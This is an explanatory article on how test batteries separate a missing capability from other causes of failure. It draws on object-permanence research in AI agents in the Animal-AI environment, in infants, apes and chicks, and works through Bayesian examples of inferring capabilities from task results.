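# Confounded benchmark failures: how test batteries separate a missing capability from other causes of failure

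## What does a failed task say about an agent's capabilities?

A benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Most tasks draw on several abilities at once, so a system can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability the designers meant to test. Researchers call a failure confounded when a factor other than the one under study could have caused it. The usual remedy is a test battery, a set of tasks whose results make sense only when read together. AI researchers took this approach largely from work on animals and infants. Much of this work concerns object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when one cannot perceive them.

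*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which an agent in a simulated arena watches a reward disappear behind one of three walls. To collect the reward, the agent must see it, understand that it still exists when hidden (object permanence), remember which wall hides it, and get there over ramps and around the wall. An agent that never reaches the reward may lack object permanence, but it may also have forgotten which wall to go to, got stuck on a ramp, or been unable to see a small ball at that distance. The trial is recorded as the same failure in every case.

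Here object permanence is the target capability, and vision, memory and navigation are supporting capabilities. A demand is how much of a capability a task requires, and a demand on anything other than the target is an auxiliary demand. Demands differ between instances, which are versions of a task with fixed positions, sizes and timings. Moving the reward farther away raises the demand on navigation, and shrinking it raises the demand on vision, but neither change makes the task a harder test of object permanence.

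A pass is no easier to interpret. Burden and colleagues describe a simpler task in which the reward rolls leftwards behind a screen. An agent with object permanence can fail it by taking a roundabout route and running out of time. An agent without object permanence can pass it out of habit, if earlier training happened to reward going forward some number of steps and then turning left. That habit is a shortcut strategy, a rule that lets an agent pass some test tasks without the target capability. Melanie Mitchell, in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, describes an image classifier that used a shortcut to identify malignant skin cancers. It succeeded partly by detecting whether the photograph contained a ruler, which was less common in photographs of harmless growths.

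Burden and colleagues connect both difficulties to underdetermination, in which the evidence fits more than one explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* separates two forms of it, which correspond closely to failing and passing. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is wrong without showing what. For example, the prediction "an agent with object permanence will fetch the reward" holds only if the agent can also see, remember and climb. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics, blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, by postulating a planet called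 Vulcan, which does not exist. An evaluator who blames a failure on poor eyesight could likewise be right or wrong, and has to check the eyesight separately. The other form arises when several theories fit a confirmed prediction, as object permanence and the forward-then-left habit both fit a pass.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. Speakers make false starts, lose track of long sentences and get distracted, so a recording of ordinary talk reflects their knowledge only indirectly. Chomsky argued that competence is only one of the factors behind performance, and that linguists have to infer it from data that the other factors also affect.

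Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction between performance and competence to AI. A baby who drops a favourite toy may know that it will fall but have poor motor control. Machines face constraints too. An image classifier often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can describe a photograph in any words. The two also receive different images, since human vision is sharp only at the centre. Firestone concedes that the distinction's theoretical status is still disputed, but argues that comparisons between different kinds of mind go wrong without it.

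AI evaluation researchers more often use the word "capability" for what an agent is able to do. They cannot observe a capability directly, so they must infer it from behaviour. Performance is what the agent did on a given occasion. Unlike Chomsky's idealised competence, a capability comes in degrees, and Burden and colleagues place it on the same scale as the demand it has to meet. For example, an agent with a navigation capability of 20 metres reliably reaches rewards much closer than that, reaches about half of those 20 metres away, and fails to reach those much farther away.

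### The Animal-AI environment

The three-wall task runs in a simulator called Animal-AI. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019, *The Animal-AI Environment*) built it so that AI researchers could copy experiments from animal psychology, and Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) describe a later version in a paper with the same title. The arena is a fenced square of 40 by 40 units, and the agent, one unit across, sees it in first person. At each time step the agent can move forwards or backwards, turn six degrees to either side, combine a move with a turn, or do nothing, which gives it nine possible actions. Some spheres carry rewards and others penalties, and designers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and zones that hurt the agent. They can also freeze the agent at the start, so that it has to watch a reward move out of sight before it can act. An episode ends at the time limit or earlier,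 and the agent passes if its total reward reaches a threshold set by the researcher.

Even in this simple setting, the score depends partly on auxiliary demands such as speed. The agent loses a small amount of reward at every step, and the losses add up to one point over the full time limit. If the reward is worth one point and the pass mark is 0.6, an agent that heads for the correct wall but takes half the time limit to get there ends with 0.5. It fails because it was too slow, not because it lacks object permanence.

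Beyret and colleagues explain that experimenters who work with animals can usually assume, or have already shown, that a rat in a maze can walk and tell shapes apart, and that it wants the food. Nobody can assume the equivalent for an artificial agent, which may never have learned to get around an obstacle, so every supporting capability is in doubt along with the one being tested.

### How much one failure reveals

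A single failure is weak evidence, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the three-wall task needs exactly four capabilities: object permanence, vision, memory and navigation. Suppose also that an agent has each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and passes exactly when it has all four. It then passes with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 and fails with probability 0.59.

Now the agent fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that object permanence is missing equals the probability that it is missing and the agent fails, divided by the probability of failing at all. An agent without object permanence always fails under these assumptions, so the result is 0.20 / 0.59 = 0.34. The failure has raised the probability from 0.20 to 0.34, and it has done exactly the same for vision, memory and navigation. The odds are still about two to one that object permanence is intact. (The four figures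 add up to more than 1 because an agent can lack several capabilities at once, as about 31% of failing agents in this example do.)

It helps to add a control task, which matches the test task except that it does not require the target capability. Here the control would require vision, memory and navigation but not object permanence. Transparent walls would not make a good control, because they would keep the reward in view and so remove the need for memory as well as object permanence. With a good control, the probabilities shift much more.

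| What the evaluator has observed | Probability that object permanence is missing | Probability that vision is missing (likewise memory, navigation) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Failed the test task | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Failed the test task, passed the control | 1 | 0 |
| Failed both | 0.20 | 0.41 |

If the agent passes the control, the three supporting capabilities must be present, and only a lack of object permanence can explain the failure. If it also fails the control, the probability that object permanence is missing returns to its initial 0.20. Something else was enough to cause both failures, so failing the test task is no evidence about object permanence.

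The certainty in the third row depends on there being no luck and no slips. In a version with both, passing the control still proves the supporting capabilities, but the agent slips on one in ten attempts at the test task even when it has everything it needs, and an agent without object permanence picks one of the three walls at random. An agent without object permanence then fails with probability 0.7, compared with 0.1 for an agent that has it. After a passed control and a failed test, the probability that object permanence is missing is 0.64 instead of 1. A second failure, on a fresh instance with independent luck, raises it to 0.92. This is one reason batteries contain many instances of each task.

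### Two agents with the same score

Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks passed, which omits the pattern the calculation relied on. For example, a benchmark might have 100 instances, 25 of each kind below. Agent A lacks object permanence, agent B cannot climb ramps, and neither has any other weakness.

| Kind of instance | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in view, flat floor | pass | pass |
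| Reward in view, ramps | pass | fail |
| Reward out of sight, flat floor | fail | pass |
| Reward out of sight, ramps | fail | fail |
| Overall score | 50% | 50% |

On a new task that hides rewards on a flat floor, A will always fail and B will always pass. If the task instead puts the rewards in plain view at the top of ramps, the results reverse. Someone who knows only the scores would expect each agent to succeed half the time on either task.

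Real agents with similar scores also seem to differ in their capabilities. Burden and colleagues reanalysed the results of 68 agents that had entered a competition in the Animal-AI environment, using 69 simple instances in which the agent had to reach a reward. They estimated each agent's capabilities with a measurement layout, a Bayesian model that links task demands and capabilities to the probability of success. An entrant called daydayup passed 52% of the instances and another called AirbrainNM passed 54%. On a navigation scale from 0 to 5.3, daydayup scored 3.48 and AirbrainNM 1.50. On a vision scale from 0 to 1.9, daydayup scored 0.74 and AirbrainNM 1.32. These estimates suggest that daydayup is more likely to reach a large reward far away, and AirbrainNM to find a tiny one nearby. However, the estimates are rough, and the standard deviation of daydayup's navigation score is 1.26.

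Better evidence comes from how well the estimates predicted new results. Burden and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the instances, predicted each agent's chances of passing them from its estimated capabilities, and repeated this 15 times. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of instances overall, these predictions had a smaller error than predictions from the average score. The results of agents that passed or failed nearly everything varied too little for there to be much to predict. Navigation and vision were correlated across the 68 agents, which counts against one assumption in the calculation above and suggests that an evaluator who finds one weakness in a real agent should probably expect others.

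### Deployment, and claims that AI lacks something

Someone deciding where to use a system has to know which capability failed. Agent A would be a poor choice for any job in which things pass out of view, even with a better motor, while Agent B might need only a better motor. The cause of failure also affects how long a negative result stays true. An agent that fails because it lacks object permanence will still fail with better vision. But if vision was the only obstacle, a better camera can turn steady failure into steady success with no change in what the agent understands, and an evaluator who had recorded object permanence as missing would not have expected that success.

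The same mistake affects general claims about what AI systems cannot do. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf call it auxiliary oversight, the tendency to assume that a language model that fails a test of some competence must lack it. But the way a test asks its questions can add demands of its own. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, lists prompt format and output limits among the factors that can affect a model's result. It also warns against the opposite error of reading human-like abilities into a system too readily, because a correct answer can come from memorised test items or surface cues.

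It is still possible to show that a capability is missing. Firestone gives the example of chimpanzees, which do not learn to speak even when they grow up around people. Their vocal tract might have been the only obstacle, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among humans and taught him American Sign Language, which needs no voice. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Since the vocal tract, the most obvious other explanation, could not account for this failure, it became safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, though this is still not certain.

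## How did infant and animal research separate missing knowledge from failed search?

If an adult puts a cloth over a toy that a seven-month-old baby is reaching for, the baby usually doesn't try to get it back. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that, for the baby, the toy had stopped existing. He considered whether the baby was just too clumsy, but babies of this age can lift a cloth and grasp a toy. At about nine months they start lifting the cloth to get the toy, and Piaget dated the beginning of object permanence from then.

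Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, recount how Piaget explained behaviour that seemed to show object permanence earlier. From about four months, babies who lose sight of a moving object look further along its path. Piaget thought they were only continuing a movement they had already begun, because they tried nothing else if it failed to bring the object back. An older baby whose ball has rolled behind a cushion will lift the cushion, pull it aside or feel behind it. Piaget therefore attributed the early successes to something like a shortcut strategy, but took the early failures as evidence that babies lacked object permanence.

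Babies who have just begun to search for hidden objects make what psychologists call the A-not-B error. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and the baby finds it there. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the baby watches, and the baby goes back to A. Piaget took this as evidence that the baby still thought of the toy as tied to the action that had produced it before. But the baby might instead have forgotten where the toy went, or been unable to hold back a reach that had just worked. Younger babies, who do not search at all, perhaps cannot yet combine two actions, removing the cover and then grasping the toy.

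### Forgetting and habit

If forgetting causes the error, the error should depend on how long the baby has to wait. Diamond and Goldman-Rakic (1989), in *Comparison of human infants and rhesus monkeys on Piaget's AB task*, tested 25 infants every two weeks, from when each could first uncover a hidden toy until 12 months of age. The experimenter hid the toy in one of two wells in a table and covered both. During the delay, a parent held the baby's arms and the experimenter called out and counted aloud to make the baby look up, because a baby who kept staring at the correct well would not need to remember where the toy was.

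The error appeared at an average delay of 2 seconds at seven and a half months, 3 seconds at eight months, 6 seconds at nine months and more than 10 seconds by twelve months. For six infants over 11 months old, shortening the delay by 2 or 3 seconds within a single session made the errors disappear. A baby who did not know that hidden objects exist should have failed at both delays, so these results favour a memory explanation over Piaget's.

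But forgetting does not explain which trials went wrong. Babies reached correctly on 79% of trials when the toy stayed where they had just found it, but on only 34% when it moved to the other well, although the delay was the same. Bjork and Cummings (1984) had complained that nobody had asked whether babies of this age reliably go to A. That is a fair question, because with only two places to search, every wrong reach on a B trial is a reach to A. But a baby who was guessing would be right half the time, not 34% of the time. The percentages exaggerate the contrast because they come from sessions that Diamond and Goldman-Rakic had already classified as showing the error, though 90% of sessions between seven and a half and nine months did show it.

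Diamond and Goldman-Rakic concluded that the task requires both memory and the ability to suppress a habit. Some babies uncovered A, did not look inside, and went straight to B. Occasionally a baby looked at B while reaching for A.

They also gave the task to adult rhesus monkeys. Four had lost the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to hold information in mind, in surgery. With a 2-second delay, these monkeys chose correctly 63% of the time and made the same kind of errors as the infants. Monkeys that had lost the parietal cortex instead scored 98%, as did monkeys that had not had surgery, so surgery alone did not cause the errors. Before surgery, one of the prefrontal monkeys had passed a nearly identical test with delays of up to 120 seconds; afterwards, it failed at 2 seconds. The operation seems unlikely to have removed the monkey's understanding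 that hidden food still exists. Damage to memory and self-control is therefore enough to produce the error, though infants could still make it for another reason.

The role of habit remains disputed. In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997) point out that babies make the error even when they have never reached for the toy at A and have only watched someone hide and reveal it there. They also cite an experiment in which babies sometimes searched in the wrong place with the toy in plain view. When those babies had a third place to search, they chose it as often as A, which looks more like random error than irresistible habit. Diamond, in a later reply to Munakata, still described the error as a competition between short-term recall and a rewarded response.

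### Measuring looking instead of reaching

None of this explains why younger babies do not search at all. Piaget observed that babies begin to carry out one action in order to make another possible at about nine months, just when they begin to search, so younger babies may fail because they cannot yet carry out the sequence of actions that searching requires. To test object permanence without requiring such a sequence, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman measured how long babies looked.

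Their 21 infants, averaging five months and twelve days old, sat in front of a screen hinged to the floor like a drawbridge. The screen swung back and forth through 180 degrees until the babies grew bored, a procedure called habituation. The experimenters then stood a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the rising screen hid the box, swung 120 degrees until it touched the box, and returned. In the impossible event, it hid the box and then swung the full 180 degrees, apparently through the space the box occupied. A one-way mirror and a second, identical chamber produced the illusion.

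The two explanations predicted opposite results. Babies who knew the box was still there should have looked longer at the impossible event, while those for whom it had ceased to exist should have looked longer at the possible one, because the shorter swing was new to them. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.0004).

The infants might have found the full swing more interesting, so the experimenters ran a control with 22 other infants, in which the box stood to one side and both swings were possible. These infants showed no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first looked at it longer on the first pair of trials. Baillargeon (1987) later used a similar method in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* and found that babies as young as three and a half months also looked longer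 at the impossible event.

### Surprise or familiarity?

A baby who has not finished taking in an event sometimes prefers to see more of it. The infants had just spent several minutes watching the full swing, so they might have looked longer at the impossible event because it contained that familiar movement. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) tested this in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* They split 36 infants into three groups, habituated each group to a different event, and then showed every infant the same four events. The table gives the average looking times in seconds.

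| Event during habituation | Full swing, no box | Short swing, box (possible) | Full swing, box (impossible) | Short swing, no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full swing, no box | 11.0 | 18.7 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Short swing, box | 20.4 | 10.4 | 18.9 | 16.4 |
| Full swing, box (impossible) | 13.3 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 20.1 |

Each group looked longest at the event that differed from its habituation event in both the swing and the presence of the box. If impossibility had held the babies' attention, they would have looked longer at the impossible event whatever they had seen before. Once Bogartz and colleagues accounted for these changes, impossibility explained essentially none of the remaining differences in looking time (p = 0.92). In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had seen fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

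This objection is serious but not decisive. Only the top row repeats the original procedure. It covers just 12 infants, and the difference between their looking times for the possible and impossible events was not statistically significant. Also, if familiarity explained the preference, infants in the 1985 control experiment should have preferred the full swing too, since they had grown used to it, but overall they did not. That control was not a perfect match, though. Before the test, its infants looked at the box for about nine seconds at a time, compared with three in the main experiment, and this could have changed what interested them.

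Another suggestion was that infants prefer more motion. The 1985 control also counts against this, as do the habituation data from Bogartz and colleagues. Infants watched the full swing without a box for an average total of 244 seconds, and the short swing with a box for 243.

In *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) argue that when infants look longer at an unexpected event, this is evidence that they had an expectation, provided the controls are appropriate. They also note that failures are hard to interpret in tasks that require action. Measuring looking instead of reaching removes the need to plan a movement, but it makes the result depend on everything else that can hold a baby's attention.

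Looking-time and search results can still disagree after children learn to search well. *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events* (Hood, Carey and Prasada, 2000) turned looking-time experiments into search tasks for 153 two-year-olds. The children failed to search in the right place for a ball that had fallen behind a screen, where a hidden shelf blocked its path. Two-year-olds can easily combine two actions, so difficulty doing that probably doesn't explain their failure.

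### The same action for visible and hidden toys

Munakata and colleagues tested the planning explanation directly. They trained seven-month-olds to retrieve a distant toy by pulling the towel it stood on, then placed either a transparent or an opaque screen in front of the toy. The action was the same with both screens, so if planning were the only obstacle, infants who had learned it should have done equally well with either.

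Babies also pull towels for fun. McCall (1996), in *Object Representation and Means/Ends Coordination*, notes the same problem in the classic search task, where a baby may lift the cloth without trying to find the toy. Munakata and colleagues therefore included trials with no toy and measured how much more often babies acted when there was one. The table shows the percentage of trials on which they pulled the towel or, in two further experiments, pressed a button that made the toy slide towards them. Each experiment had 12 infants.

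| Experiment | Transparent, toy | Transparent, no toy | Opaque, toy | Opaque, no toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Towel | 73% | 33% | 46% | 36% |
| 2. Button | 54% | 40% | 40% | 43% |
| 3. Button, revised training | 67% | 41% | 51% | 50% |

When the screen was transparent, babies acted more often if there was a toy to get, but when it was opaque, the toy made little or no difference. In the second experiment, the toy slid under the screen, which answered the objection that babies might take the opaque screen for a wall that the toy could not get through. A single press was enough, which also ruled out the possibility that babies needed to see the toy moving closer to keep pulling. In the first two experiments, however, the babies had learned the action with visible toys and might not have realised that it would work for hidden ones. The third experiment gave them equal practice with both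 screens, and the difference remained.

These results rule out planning as the whole explanation, at least for babies who can learn the action (another 28 never reached the training standard). But they do not show that object permanence was missing. The transparent screen, like the transparent walls in the three-wall task, removes the need for memory as well as for object permanence. The memory demand was small, with an average wait of only half a second to two seconds before babies could act, but Munakata and colleagues accept that memory or attention could still explain the results. They think a lack of motivation is less likely. In the third experiment, babies pressed the button on about half of the opaque trials, so they were willing to act, but they did so whether or not there was a toy.

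Their own explanation is that a baby's representation of a hidden object strengthens gradually. A weak representation might be enough to make a baby look longer when something unexpected happens, but not enough to guide a reach. To show that this could work, they trained a small neural network on sequences in which a barrier passed in front of a ball. With training, the network got better at predicting that the ball would reappear, and it learned this sooner for short disappearances than for long ones. The simulation cannot show that babies learn this way, but if they do, there is no particular age at which a baby acquires object permanence, and a reaching test and a looking test can give different results without either being faulty.

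Testing whether babies reach in the dark again removed one confound but introduced others. Five-month-olds will reach for an object after the lights go out, when they have no cover to move. That fits the planning explanation, but Munakata and colleagues reply that babies in the dark also don't see a cover where the toy used to be, a sight that might overpower a weak representation of the toy. Shinskey and Munakata (2003) add that the dark and light versions have typically differed in other ways, including whether the object makes a sound and how much practice the babies get.

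### Apes, chicks and simpler rules

Animal researchers face the same difficulty, and they cannot explain the task in words. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery, published in 2007, to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. In the simplest hidden-food task, the participant watches the experimenter hide food under cups and then chooses where to look. In the object permanence task, a small container carries the food to one of the cups, so the participant has to infer where it went. Both tasks require eyesight, an interest in food and the ability to choose a cup. An ape that passes the first task but fails the second therefore has more trouble with the unseen movement than with these basic demands, although the second task also requires more memory and attention. Across all the physical tasks, the children and chimpanzees performed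 similarly.

An ape can also pass a cup task by choosing the last cup the experimenter touched. Many animal studies run so many trials that the animals could learn such a rule during the study. One remedy is to add trials in which the experimenter touches an empty cup last, so that the rule leads to the wrong choice. Relatively few studies have combined such controls with a small number of trials.

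Researchers can use newly hatched chicks to test whether an animal needs to learn object permanence. The review *Origins of Knowledge* explains that human babies have had months to learn about objects by the time researchers can test them. Chicks can walk soon after hatching, and experimenters can control almost everything the chicks see. Through imprinting, a chick also becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it meets, normally its mother, and tries to stay near it, so it has a reason to search for that object.

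Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, let chicks imprint on an object and then made it disappear. Given two screens that differed in height, width or slant, the chicks consistently chose the only one that could have hidden the object. Chicks that had never been able to touch or peck the object did just as well, so they had not learned its size and solidity by handling it. But a chick that preferred large, upright screens would make the same choices. A smaller object that fitted behind either screen would expose such a preference, because the chick would still favour the larger screen.

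According to the review *Thinking chickens*, chicks pass some tests with completely hidden objects but fail others, and they often do better when the task draws on their social tendencies. Failure with a less attractive goal could therefore reflect weak motivation.

Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, controlled the chicks' experience much more strictly. They hatched eight chicks in darkness and raised them for four days in chambers with video screens, where a single virtual object moved around and never passed behind anything. In the test, two virtual screens rose from the floor and the object went behind one of them. A trial began only when the chick approached the object, which ensured the chick was awake and interested. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen during the first minute. In a harder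 version, one screen slid to the centre, covered the object and carried it back to the side, and seven of the eight chicks chose correctly. The preference was weak by the second minute, so a longer test could have mistaken forgetting for a lack of object permanence.

A second experiment tested whether contrary experience could override object permanence. Four chicks grew up seeing an object always reappear from behind the screen it had gone behind, while four others saw it always reappear from behind the opposite screen. After thousands of such events, both groups still went to the screen where the object had disappeared. Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence. Experience does have some effect, since earlier work found that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence.

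The groups were small, but each chick in the first experiment completed more than 700 test trials, so its choices were probably not luck. The chicks may have followed a simple rule of going to wherever something last moved. This rule would lead a chick to the correct screen in both versions of the first experiment, because the last movement was either the object disappearing behind that screen or the screen itself sliding back. It would also produce the result of the second experiment in both groups, and if it is inborn, it could easily survive thousands of contrary examples. The remedy for the cup tasks would work here too. Researchers could move the empty screen last, after the object has disappeared, and see which screen the chick approaches.

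## How is a set of contrasting tasks designed?

A chick that goes to wherever something last moved behaves just like a chick with object permanence, unless an experimenter moves the empty screen last. To design a battery, researchers have to find cases like this in advance for every explanation they take seriously. Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022) did this for artificial agents in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*. Their battery, O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence In Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites), consists of psychology experiments adapted into tasks in the Animal-AI environment. According to Burden and colleagues, it has over 13,000 instances that require object permanence and over 250,000 basic ones that don't.

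*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses about 4,200 of these instances to compare trained agents with children. The selection contains three types of test task, a set of controls for each type, and some basic tasks.

### Cups, holes and a blackout

The cup tasks are versions of the three-wall task and come from the Primate Cognition Test Battery. The agent watches a reward fall behind one of three walls, then chooses which of three ramps to climb. Each ramp leads into a "cup" that the agent can't leave, so one wrong choice means failure. If the agent could leave, it could look in every cup and find the reward without understanding or remembering anything.

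In the grid tasks, the agent watches from the top of a large ramp as the reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. It then has to drop into the same hole. The extra holes make guessing less likely to succeed. An agent that guesses has a 1 in 243 chance of choosing correctly five times in a row with three cups, and about a 1 in 250,000 chance with twelve holes.

The chick tasks come from Chiandetti and Vallortigara's experiments. The simulator freezes the agent while a reward rolls from the centre of the arena towards one side, where a wall may hide it. Some arenas have a wall on each side and others have only one. Sometimes the lights go out while the reward is still equally far from both sides. When they come back on, the reward is out of sight and the agent has to infer where it went. It can use the direction the reward was rolling, or whether only one wall is large enough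 to hide it. In an example Burden and colleagues describe, the reward changes direction in the dark, so the agent has to rely on the walls.

Each type has controls that keep the general layout but leave the reward in view.

| Task type | What the control changes | Test instances | Control instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | The walls are transparent or absent | 1,512 | 432 |
| Grid | The holes are too shallow to hide the reward | 192 | 240 |
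| Chick | The reward rolls to a place where the agent can see it | 126 | 1,454 |

### Why artificial agents need basic tasks

The basic tasks combine the same objects in simpler ways. The reward may roll across the arena, sit on a platform at the top of a ramp, or lie beyond a wall or a patch of lava (a red zone the agent must avoid). In one task, the agent starts on a platform with the reward on its right and lava on its left.

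The basic tasks check the supporting capabilities that experimenters can usually take for granted in an ape. Even with animals, such assumptions have limits, and Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart warn that comparisons between species are valid only if the tasks capture differences in cognitive ability rather than in the circumstances of the test. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, may have learned only what its training encouraged. It has no hunger and approaches green spheres only because it has learned to. If its training contained no ramps, it may push against the side of one until time runs out. An evaluator who used only the test tasks could mistake any of these gaps for a lack of object permanence.

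Training an agent on the test tasks can also make it look more capable than it is. Beyret and colleagues kept the first Animal-AI battery secret during the competition for which they built it, to find out how well agents would do with no prior knowledge of the tests. They expected that, once the tasks were public, researchers would need to disclose how they had trained their agents. Otherwise, nobody could tell a general skill at finding food from practice on particular tests.

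### What each kind of agent should do

Before testing any agents, a designer can write down how each kind of agent would do on each task. The table below does this for five agents. Voudouris and colleagues programmed a version of the agent that approaches only visible rewards, to compare with the trained agents. It has no memory and follows fixed rules for approaching rewards, avoiding red zones and getting around walls.

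The last two agents in the table follow shortcut strategies when the reward is out of sight and approach it normally when they can see it. The predictions do not account for luck. They also assume that the agent with the ramp problem cannot go up or down ramps, and that the chick test includes a blackout and the reward is hidden behind the largest wall.

| Agent | Basic ramp task | Cup control | Cup test | Grid control | Grid test | Chick control | Chick test |
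|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has every capability | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Approaches only visible rewards | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Has object permanence but cannot use ramps | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Goes to where it last saw the reward | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Goes behind the largest wall | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
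| *Pairs of agents separated, out of 10* | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A task separates two agents if one passes it and the other fails. The basic ramp task, the cup control and the grid control separate the agent that cannot use ramps from the other four. The cup and grid tests separate the fully capable agent and the last-seen agent from the other three. The last-seen agent and the agent that approaches only visible rewards fail the chick test, while the other three pass. The chick control separates none of these five, but it would expose an agent that could not steer or had never learned to approach rewards.

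Voudouris and colleagues explain that the battery needs both cup and chick tasks because each type defeats a shortcut that works on the other. Going to where the reward was last visible works for cups and holes, because the reward stays where it disappeared. In a chick task with a blackout, the agent last saw the reward in the middle of the arena, so an agent following this rule goes there and fails. Going behind the largest wall works for many chick tasks, but it doesn't help with three cups whose walls are equally wide, or with a grid that has no walls.

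The test tasks are not enough without the controls and basic tasks. The agent that cannot use ramps has object permanence and the agent that goes behind the largest wall does not, yet they have identical results on all three tests. Adding the basic ramp task separates them. Three columns (the basic ramp task, the cup test and the chick test) are enough to give each of the five agents a different pattern, and the other columns help test for explanations that are not in the table.

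For example, an agent could combine the two shortcuts by going to where it last saw the reward and, if nothing there could hide it, going behind the largest wall. This agent would pass every column. However, Voudouris and colleagues note that the largest-wall rule fails on some chick tasks, and those could expose the combined rule too.

The number of instances in each task also matters. A last-seen agent with no other weakness would score at least 93% overall, because it would pass all the cup and grid tests, which make up 1,704 of the 1,830 instances. Only the chick tests can show its weakness, so an evaluator has to look at those results separately.

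### Making the explanations disagree

For any two explanations that are still plausible, the set needs at least one task on which they predict different results. Melanie Mitchell illustrates this with Clever Hans in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a talk at the NeurIPS 2025 AI conference. Hans was a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. People suspected the trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

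The horse Clever Hans still tapped out correct answers to arithmetic questions when his trainer was absent, so he did not depend on cues from his trainer. He could still have been either doing arithmetic or reading the questioner's face. Both explanations predict a correct answer when the questioner knows the answer and Hans can see the questioner's face. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the cases where the predictions differ. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. He had been watching for small changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping.

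### Matching the controls

The controls in O-PIAAGETS come close to removing only the demand on object permanence, but each also changes something else.

The controls all keep the reward in view, so an agent that passes the cup control and fails the cup test could lack either memory or object permanence. The ambiguity matters less for Voudouris and colleagues' purposes, because they treat remembering unseen objects as a necessary part of object permanence. An evaluator who wants to separate the two can vary how long the reward stays hidden, as Diamond and Goldman-Rakic did with infants. In the instances Burden and colleagues used, the reward stays hidden for up to four seconds. Varying the delay never removes the memory demand entirely, because the agent still has to remember where it is going on the way.

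Transparent walls may also be harder than opaque ones, since an agent that has never encountered glass might try to go straight through it. The basic tasks include detours around transparent walls, which can reveal this problem.

The grid control has shallower holes than the test, which may make steering easier. To test their statistical method, Burden and colleagues simulated the results of 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses. One agent has object permanence but controls its movements poorly, and often falls into the wrong hole on its way to a more distant one. The simulation includes this problem only in the test, not in the control. A real agent like this could pass the control more often than the test for reasons unrelated to object permanence. A control with deep holes and transparent ground around them would match the test more closely.

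When the chick test includes a blackout, the agent must know that the reward still exists and also work out where it went. An agent could have object permanence and still be poor at that inference.

When an agent fails a control, the matching test can't show whether it has the target capability, but another type of task might. For example, an agent that cannot use ramps can still be tested for object permanence with the chick tasks, though not with the cup tasks. This is a good reason to test the target capability in several settings with different auxiliary demands.

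### Varying one thing at a time

If distant rewards always stay hidden for longer, an agent with a poor memory and an agent that cannot travel far will fail the same instances. To tell these agents apart, a designer needs to include some nearby rewards that stay hidden for a long time and some distant rewards that are hidden only briefly.

Even a large battery can leave some demands confounded. In the selection that Burden and colleagues used, the cup tests are the only object permanence tests without platforms. If an agent passes them but fails the grid and chick tests, the cause might be the platforms or something else those two types share. The basic tasks with platforms can help distinguish between these causes.

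Combining every level of every demand requires many instances. Four delays, four distances, three positions and three reward sizes, with or without ramps and with or without lava, make 576 combinations. Matching each with a control doubles that to 1,152.

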